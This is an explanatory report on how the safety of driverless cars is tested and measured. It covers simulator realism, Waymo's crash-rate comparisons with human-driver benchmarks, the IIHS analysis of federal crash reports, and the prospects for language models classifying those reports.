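These procedures work only if the simulator is realistic in the ways that matter for each test. If simulated conditions are easier than real driving, the tests miss real failures, while unrealistic sensor images or traffic lead engineers to look for faults that don't exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies of this problem. Only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not establish which differences between the simulator and the road would change a test result from a pass to a fail.

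NVIDIA's basic check is to simulate a recorded drive with the same software and sensor data, and measure how much the simulated drive differs from the real one. This works only for the release that made the recording, because a new release may drive differently.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs of real and simulated drives to improve estimates of performance on the road. They use a standard statistical method called control variates:

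estimate = road average − b × (simulated average for the paired drives − simulated average for all drives)

Suppose 100 paired drives average 2.0 hard-braking events on the road and 2.4 in simulation, while 10,000 simulated drives average 2.1. The 100 drives were evidently harder than usual, so with b = 1, the corrected estimate is 2.0 − (2.4 − 2.1) = 1.7.

The gain depends on how closely simulated results correlate with road results. With many simulated drives, 100 pairs give an estimate as precise as about 526 road drives would if the correlation is 0.9, but only 110 if it is 0.3. Nobody could measure the correlation for serious crashes from 100 pairs, because the road drives would almost certainly include none.

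Developers disagree about whose simulator is most realistic. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the autonomous-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own comparison of paired real and simulated driving. Waymo responded that its own simulator "embodies the highest level of realism to date", based on internal benchmarks. That simulator, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, generates both camera and lidar data. Neither claim establishes that a simulator is accurate enough for safety testing, because a high average over ordinary driving could hide large errors in the second before a crash. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argued that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on them.

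### Reusing the same tests

Even a realistic simulator can give misleading results if engineers keep tuning the software to the same recordings. If software fails in 1,000 different rare situations, and each comes up once in 10 million hours, it will fail about once per 10,000 hours, so a 60,000-hour test set should contain about six failures. Once engineers fix those six and run the set again, they have 60,000 hours without a failure. That is apparently enough to meet NVIDIA's target of one per 20,000 hours, but 994 of the situations remain and the true failure rate has hardly changed. In practice the error would be smaller, because fixes usually help in similar situations too. Testing the software on a new set of drives would reveal the error.

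Topan and colleagues list this problem, known as overfitting, among the challenges for their framework, but give no rule for retiring old test data. Large operators can avoid it more easily because they can record new data quickly. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's fleet drives 60,000 hours in less than two days, although labelling the recordings would take much longer. A small developer may have to reuse its recordings for years, and should at least keep some hidden from its engineers.

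### What outsiders can check

None of the three accounts lets an outsider check a particular release. NVIDIA's document gives illustrative targets and no test results. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's plans for managing the safety of a driverless system, including its testing strategy, but that assessment does not show that the software passed its tests. Kodiak publishes no crash-rate estimates from its risk model. Favaro and colleagues leave out Waymo's numerical targets, and their paper gives one threshold as "X%". The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work within the company.

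Waymo describes its criteria as the most detailed account that any autonomous-vehicle company had published, and notes that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a system is ready. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some tests private, since publishing them would make it easier to tune software to pass. But they could release their targets and overall results without revealing the test scenes.

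Waymo also responds that crash data from its service confirm its pre-deployment predictions. Outsiders can examine those data, but the data combine many releases, so outsiders can use them to evaluate the company's approval process as a whole but not its decision on any one update.

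## Comparing crash rates with human drivers: Waymo's public data

Since September 2024, Waymo has published a running comparison between its cars and human drivers on a website called the Safety Impact Data Hub. The company compares crashes on its driverless miles with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The latest update, from 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the estimate for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

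Waymo's cars record every mile they drive and nearly every collision, even minor ones. Records of human driving are much less complete, so most of the disagreement is about how to estimate the human crash rate.

### Counting the same crashes on both sides

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files under the Standing General Order. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The human figures come from police reports, which leave out most collisions this minor, so Waymo concentrates on crashes in which someone reported an injury, an airbag went off, or someone died or was seriously injured. It counts these crashes regardless of who was hurt or at fault.

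Waymo used to compare crashes with minor damage too. But since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a bump that causes $1,000 of damage or less if another vehicle ran into theirs. No human crash data follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) announced it would drop the comparison.

Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a cyclist, the crash isn't included in Waymo's crash rate.

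The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. If a Waymo car travels 100 miles and collides with a human driver, Waymo's data would include one crash in 100 miles, because it excludes the other driver's miles. Waymo's crash rate would be twice that of the first two drivers, although its car and each of those drivers crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles gives a rate of 1 per 100 miles for both Waymo and the human drivers.

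The choice matters because each police-reported crash involves an average of 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 such crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) lists the Illinois disengagement study among those that compared the wrong units. Correcting the units would reduce the direct estimate for Waymo's early test cars from about 12 times the human rate to less than 7 times.

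### Injury crashes missing from police records

The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore assumes that 100 injury crashes took place for every 68 in the human data, which raises the human rate by 47%. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, though some of those probably go unreported too.

The 32% underreporting estimate is a national figure drawn from several sources. It has no simple margin of error, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. If police missed half of all injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 87% lower.

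### Adjusting for where the cars drive

Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where human drivers crash more often. Waymo therefore weights the human rate in each district by its own mileage there:

human benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in district × human crash rate in district) ÷ total Waymo miles

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their city average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If Waymo does 60% of its driving in the centre, its human benchmark is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. A Waymo rate of 2.2 would then be 50% below the benchmark, but only 21% below the city average.

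Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, using map squares of about 1.3 square kilometres, police reports from 2022 and 21.9 million Waymo miles. The adjustment raised the human injury-crash rate by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. In San Francisco it initially lowered the rate, because Waymo's first 100,000 miles there were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city. A comparison with the city average would have been too favourable to the cars at first, then too unfavourable once the service reached the north-east of the city.

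Streets within one square can still differ a lot. Chen and colleagues could not use much smaller squares, because the traffic data lack detail on local roads and police sometimes record locations imprecisely. They expect large squares to make the adjustment too small. But it could be too large if Waymo's routes avoid the worst junctions in a square.

The hub does not adjust for time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did so in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using hourly traffic data, for 127 million miles through September 2025. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, and Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving at night than people did. After adjusting for place and time, the researchers found 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 88%. According to Waymo (2026), that amounts to 359 fewer crashes, 53% of them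 between 8 pm and 4 am.

### Results through June 2026

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Human estimate | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

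The crash counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human benchmark, which could easily be larger than the three percentage points on either side of the injury result.

The count of serious crashes is particularly sensitive to missing police reports. Waymo uses these reports to classify the crashes and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate, but it would still be 90% below the human rate.

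Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 is close to the national figure in the RAND study, 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, yet the human benchmark here is 3.77. The RAND figure is the number of injured people per million miles on all American roads, including motorways. Waymo's benchmark counts every vehicle in an injury crash, covers only city streets, adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts. These are sensible choices for judging a city taxi service, but they have a large effect on the result:

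| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Also without the adjustment for location (approximate) | 1.86 | 64% |

The last row divides every city's benchmark by 1.38, the largest of the three 2024 adjustments for injury crashes, so it probably lowers the benchmarks too much. Even then, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes, so the two adjustments mainly affect the size of the advantage.

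The human data are also older than most of the Waymo miles. In the September 2025 update, Waymo still used human crashes from 2022. If human drivers have become safer since then, the published reduction is slightly too large.

### Differences between cities and types of crash

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
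| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, so the overall result depends heavily on San Francisco's benchmark. In Phoenix and Los Angeles combined, the reduction is 68%.

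The reductions also differ by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Human estimate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
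| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) also found the largest reduction at intersections, over the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, is consistent with this finding.

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those estimated for human drivers. The category includes Waymo cars hitting the vehicle ahead and other drivers hitting Waymo cars from behind. A driving system can avoid braking suddenly, but it has little control over an inattentive driver behind it.

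The airbag data suggest that Waymo's cars are often the ones struck. Airbags went off in the Waymo car 0.05 times per million miles, about a sixth of the rate for any vehicle in the crash. Front airbags usually go off in a car that runs into something, and seldom in one hit from behind. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an estimated 13 for human drivers, a difference too small to rule out chance.

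### One figure for every release

All these results pool every software and hardware version to gain statistical power. Waymo also cites the precedent of studies of automatic emergency braking, which often combine cars from several manufacturers. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because a robotaxi fleet keeps receiving new software. Scanlon and colleagues note in their paper on scientific consensus that safety technologies such as airbags tend to change more slowly once they are on sale.

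The argument about statistical power can be tested with Waymo's own rates. Suppose a release doubles the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the Poisson formula, the release must drive about 13.5 million miles. The old rate would produce about 9 injury crashes over that distance and the doubled rate about 18, and the analyst would raise the alarm at 15 or more. The same method gives the distances for other changes:

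| Change to detect | Miles needed | Time with the whole fleet | Time with 5% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes double | 13.5 million | 3.5 weeks | 69 weeks |
| Injury crashes rise by half | 45 million | 11.5 weeks | 4.4 years |
| Serious crashes double | 820 million | 4 years | 81 years |

The times are based on the fleet's recent pace of 3.9 million miles a week and on the assumption that the old rate is known exactly. That assumption is poor for serious crashes, because only three are on record.

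If Waymo replaces its software every few weeks, it could detect that a release had doubled injury crashes only around the time the next one arrived. By then the faulty release would have caused about nine extra injury crashes, which would barely change the pooled figure. Waymo relies on its release criteria, rather than this comparison, to decide whether new software is safe enough.

Limited statistical power is therefore a good reason not to publish a separate rate for every release, but a weaker reason to publish only an all-time figure. The fleet drove 50.7 million miles in one quarter, which is enough to detect a 50% rise in injury crashes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the all-time figure becomes less relevant to current performance as miles accumulate. They suggest publishing several measures, including results for recent miles or for fixed blocks of mileage. They also want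 researchers to choose the period before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering one.

The published totals allow a rough check of whether the crash rate has changed. The time-of-day study implies about 79 Waymo injury crashes in 127 million miles through September 2025, or 0.62 per million. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals for the same four cities leaves about 97 crashes in 136 million miles, or 0.71 per million. The later rate is 15% higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. The data are consistent with anything from a 14% fall to a 55% rise, and the cars may also have been driving on different streets. These figures make a doubling unlikely, but they don't establish whether the fleet has become safer.

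Comparisons between hardware generations also need to account for where the cars drove. Waymo retired its Chrysler Pacifica cars in May 2023, after 909,000 driverless miles in the quiet Phoenix suburb of Chandler. Its Jaguar I-PACE cars covered a wider area that included central Phoenix. Chen and colleagues estimated that human drivers would have had about 13% more police-reported crashes per mile on the I-PACE routes than on the Pacifica routes. An analyst who ignored location could have concluded that the newer cars were less safe. Waymo began testing the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board in 2026, and a similar problem could arise if it starts out on easier or harder streets than the existing cars.

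### Insurance claims

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have also compared rates of insurance claims for injury to other people or damage to their property. These third-party claims depend on who was responsible, so they largely exclude crashes that another driver caused. The researchers weighted human claim rates by the postal areas where Waymo drove.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added a comparison with recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021:

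| Compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of recent cars | 86% | 90% |

Waymo's advantage therefore does not come mainly from comparing new robotaxis with old cars. Insurance claims are also a useful check because the human figures don't depend on police reports. However, insurers can take a long time to settle claims, so the results arrive late. The second study's miles are only 9% of the current total, so it is weak evidence about the software on the road in 2026. Waymo employees also co-wrote both studies.

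### Choice of drivers, empty cars and freeways

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety, since these drivers are part of today's traffic. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that a Waymo car has 82% fewer injury crashes than a careful, sober driver. The crash rate of careful, sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for how many miles they travel. If it were half the published benchmark, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

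Professional drivers may be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, but had data from only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data on ride-hail drivers yet cover a wide range of crash severities.

Empty trips between passengers also complicate the comparison, because nobody inside the car can be hurt. The injury count includes people outside the car, but empty trips must still reduce it somewhat. The effect is probably modest. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes relative to human drivers is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. In single-vehicle crashes, where an empty car affects the injury count most, Waymo had no airbag deployments,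 compared with an estimated 54 for human drivers.

The human benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the comparison is fair only if Waymo's freeway miles are excluded too. As freeway service grows, it will need a separate benchmark, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides one.

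### Deaths and harms without a crash

Waymo includes deaths in its serious-crash figure but does not publish a separate comparison for them. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 3.3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if the man killed in the San Francisco crash of January 2025 were the only person killed in a crash involving a Waymo car, human drivers at the national rate would have a 16% chance of one death or none over the same distance.

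The national rate is also a poor benchmark for individual cities. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the rate of involvement in fatal crashes was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. They published rates for 50 urban areas so that the human benchmark would be settled before Waymo had driven enough miles for a comparison.

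For now, Waymo points to simulations of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations show that the software could avoid many familiar kinds of fatal crash, but not how often it would cause new ones.

Crash rates also leave out harm that occurs without a collision. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such a delay could lead to a death that would not appear in the injury count. The cars that stopped in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut could also have caused harm that was not counted, unless another vehicle hit them. Measuring these harms requires separate records of blocked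 roads and delayed emergency vehicles.

### Outside checks on company figures

Waymo has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it selects the crashes, builds the benchmark and publishes the result. The company points out that federal law requires the crash reports, that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data. The files identify each crash and show how many miles the cars drove in each map square, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

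Researchers also have a shared standard for judging such studies, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and the industry met for two days to draw up best practices. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that took part, describes the meeting in *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). Scanlon, Teoh, Kidd and other participants published the recommendations in *RAVE Checklist* (2025).

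Under the checklist, researchers should match the types of crash, driving conditions and units used for autonomous vehicles and human drivers. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash means 25% fewer crashes per mile, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 means 50% fewer, though both add 250,000 miles. Work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Kusano and colleagues assessed their own 2025 paper against the checklist, which makes their choices easier to examine but is not an independent audit.

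*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by IIHS, found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so every crash rate depends on Waymo's own count of its miles, which is hard for outsiders to verify. The lack of mileage data also prevents similar comparisons for most other fleets. As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company besides Waymo, their employer, that had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

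## Reading federal crash reports: the insurance institute's study

The crash reports behind Waymo's safety figures are public, so researchers outside the company can count the crashes themselves. Eric Teoh, David Kidd and Luke Riexinger of IIHS did this for *Rise of the machines*, released in July 2026. They had to set aside most of the reports, which companies had written for a regulator looking for defects. The rules once required a report even for minor events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

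### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued the Standing General Order, which applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators. For vehicles with an ADS, it covers crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A car can count as "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking allegedly caused another driver to hit a lamp post.

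At first, companies had to report any physical contact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and dropped some of the most minor crashes:

| Type of crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report within five days |
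| Other crash with more than $1,000 of damage | Report | Report the following month |
| $1,000 of damage or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report | Report the following month |
| $1,000 of damage or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | Report | No report |

The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting. Previously, two companies connected with the same car each had to report its crash.

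The order is set to run until April 2028. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the current version and asked the White House budget office for a new three-year approval to collect the reports. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which could reopen the argument over thresholds.

The public files are of little help in judging a software release. The report form has a field for the automation's version, but this is one of only three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the written account of the crash and whether the car was within its operating conditions. NHTSA also publishes only the month of each crash, so an outsider who knew that a release had arrived on the 15th could not sort that month's crashes into before and after.

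### When the rule changes and the driving does not

A new reporting threshold can reduce the number of reported crashes even if safety does not change. In the IIHS data, which end in December 2024, 528 of the 736 crashes in the final sample were too minor for a police report and did not involve the automated vehicle striking anything. Many of these would be exempt under the 2025 rule. If half of the 528 were no longer reported, the total would fall by 36%, to 472.

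The mix of crashes would change too. The automated vehicle struck something in 68 of the 736 crashes, or 9%. In the smaller total, those 68 would make up 14%, and a reader might conclude that the cars were hitting things more often.

Counting records instead of crashes makes the problem worse. The researchers began with 1,692 records that described only 977 separate incidents, so 42% of the records were additional reports of an incident already in the file.

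The most reliable way to compare crashes from before and after the reporting requirements changed in June 2025 is to count only those that companies had to report in both periods, such as crashes with an airbag deployment or a tow-away. This leaves far fewer crashes, so it takes longer to detect a real change. NHTSA said it kept the order's 30-second rule partly because a different period could make trends harder to compare.

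### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Many of the extra records were updates, and others were copies filed by a second company. General Motors, for example, filed a copy of each report from its subsidiary Cruise, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers filed copies of Waymo's reports.

The researchers read the written accounts of the remaining 977 incidents. They excluded 239 because the incident happened off public roads, the automation was not engaged, or there was no real crash, as when a barrier arm came down on a car. Two more accounts had too little information to use, which left 736.

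The researchers then decided which of these crashes were comparable with the ones in police records by asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Sensors matter because a light knock can break equipment worth far more than $1,000, or leave a car unable to drive itself away. The researchers counted every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, but generally not crashes in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

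The three researchers gave each account the answer that at least two of them had chosen, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car.

The question accounts for both the very minor crashes that human drivers need not report and the crashes that they should report but often don't. The researchers cite a federal estimate that more than half of all US crashes in 2019 went unreported. But a reasonable person may be more conscientious than the average driver. If the researchers had such a person in mind, they counted too many Waymo crashes and understated the company's advantage.

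As a check, the researchers looked at whether the reports mentioned police involvement. It appeared in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. The order is reassuring, but the percentages suggest that the researchers' count of 159 crashes was too low, although they inferred that it was probably too high. The last group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180. Some officers may have become involved only because the car was a robotaxi. Even if Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its crash rate would be 64% below the human rate.

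### How much the result depends on judgement

Waymo's 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, counting each vehicle involved and leaving out freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. That interval covers chance, but not the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. The study's breakdown of its coding shows what happens under stricter and looser rules:

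| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Those coded "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every crash in the final sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Dividing the raw number of federal reports by Waymo's mileage makes the cars look much more dangerous than human drivers. The same mismatch inflated the accident estimate in the 2018 Illinois study. The IIHS finding that Waymo's crash rate is below the human rate is still fairly secure. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had been wrong to reject 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

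Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on two crashes. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, but the confidence interval for that figure barely includes no difference.

Crashes per million miles fell from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This doesn't show that newer software was safer, because there were only 16 crashes in 2023 and chance could explain the fall. San Francisco's share of the miles also grew from 27% to 34%.

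### Four cities and two crashes in Austin

| City | Waymo driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

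The Austin result rests on too few crashes to show more than a little about how safe the cars are there. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles in the city and had two crashes, while human drivers would have averaged 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% above. The 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. (The institute's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the Austin difference as 4% instead of 3%, which is what the unrounded rates produce.) By Waymo's own figures, its cars have since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

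San Francisco is harder to explain because it has the lowest human crash rate of the four cities in this study but the highest in Waymo's comparison. This is partly because the researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive.

Differences in police records may explain another part of the gap between the cities. Crashes with an injury or death make up 53% of the human crashes in the San Francisco data but only 29% in Phoenix. It seems more likely that many San Francisco crashes with only property damage never enter the police data than that the city's crashes are that much worse. Arizona also had a lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California. The cities differ much less on injury crashes alone, where Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in San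 Francisco and 82% below in Phoenix. So the 35% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

The overall result does not depend much on how the cities are combined. The human average weights each city by how much people drive there, which is far more in Los Angeles than in San Francisco. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead gives a reduction of 67%.

### Why Waymo's own figure is higher

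Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the best-known IIHS figure is a 68% reduction. Most of the gap is because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%.

That near-match is less straightforward than it looks, because the two methods handle missing human crashes in opposite ways. Waymo keeps all its own reported injury crashes and raises the human rate, both for crashes that people fail to report and for the busy streets where it operates. The IIHS researchers left the human data alone and removed Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported. Both rates are therefore about 60% lower in the IIHS study than in Waymo's:

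| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's comparison, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 81% |

The agreement is good evidence that Waymo's correction for unreported crashes did not create its advantage. Both calculations use Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The IIHS result is based on only 14 injury crashes. In another seven crashes, the company didn't know whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be 72%.

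The study also gives some evidence of how much empty cars affect the injury comparison. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers in the car. If the empty cars had been carrying people, and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74%. The researchers note that putting fewer people at risk may be a real public benefit, though extra traffic from empty robotaxis could cancel it out.

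They conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety as its technology develops, because two earlier studies had found reductions of 64% and 55%. Those studies used different methods, so the comparison can't show a trend. The 50 million miles were all driven by the end of December 2024 and are less than a fifth of what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

### Only one company publishes its miles

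The final sample includes 141 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 53 involving Zoox vehicles. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for either company because no federal rule requires operators to publish their mileage.

Crash reports alone are not enough to tell whether a fleet is dangerous or just drives a lot. In 2023, the year it stopped driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise had 38 driverless crashes that the researchers judged possibly reportable. That would be 7.6 crashes per million miles if the fleet drove 5 million miles, well above the human rate in San Francisco, but 1.9 if it drove 20 million, which is below the human rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's web page for the data, has a similar warning about comparing companies by their number of crashes.

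IIHS was among the organisations that commented on the order in spring 2026. NHTSA declined to add mileage to it. The agency described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation. This position is coherent for an agency looking for defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation whatever the rate. But without mileage, the public cannot check the crash rates of most fleets, and NHTSA would not notice a gradual rise in a company's rate unless it already had a reason to request its mileage.

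Another possible source of data disappeared when NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles (Crowell, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). But the agency plans to ask for public comment on how to assess these vehicles' performance, including measures for tracking safety outcomes.

The IIHS researchers want companies to report mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also propose changes that would remove much of the need to read the accounts. NHTSA could mark one record per crash as the main one, use the injury scale that police use, and replace phrases such as "minor damage" with set categories, such as a scratched bumper or a damaged sensor. The agency has said only that it will consider better ways to present the data.

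### Can a language model do the reading?

The researchers call their method "unsustainable" because the number of crashes keeps growing. They mention another team whose reports ran only six months longer, through June 2025, and included nearly 50% more incidents. NHTSA now expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, more than five times the number of incidents the IIHS team read for all of 2021 to 2024.

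That is too much for three researchers with other work to do, but it would be manageable for an agency. If three people each spent ten minutes on every report, they would need about 2,700 hours a year between them. NHTSA estimates that companies take two hours to prepare each report, or nearly 11,000 hours in total.

Language models could do a first reading much faster. They are well suited to some of the questions, such as whether a crash happened in a car park or which vehicle hit the other from behind. The older keyword method used on disengagement reports would struggle with a sentence like "the Waymo vehicle was stopped when a van reversed into it", because the answer depends on which vehicle did what. It is harder to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The three researchers do not report how often they agreed at first, so a model's rate of disagreement with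 them cannot be compared with their own.

Companies also redact part of nearly every account, and sometimes all of it. A model needs a "not enough information" option, or it may assign a severity to a crash based on details common in other reports.

Even a model that usually agrees with people can give a misleading crash rate. Suppose it classifies the 372 driverless Waymo crashes, correctly including 90% of the 64 that the researchers counted and wrongly including 5% of the 308 that they rejected. It would agree with them on 94% of the reports, but it would count 58 real cases and 15 false ones. That total of 73 is 14% too high. The false cases outnumber the 6 missed ones because minor crashes are so much more common than serious ones.

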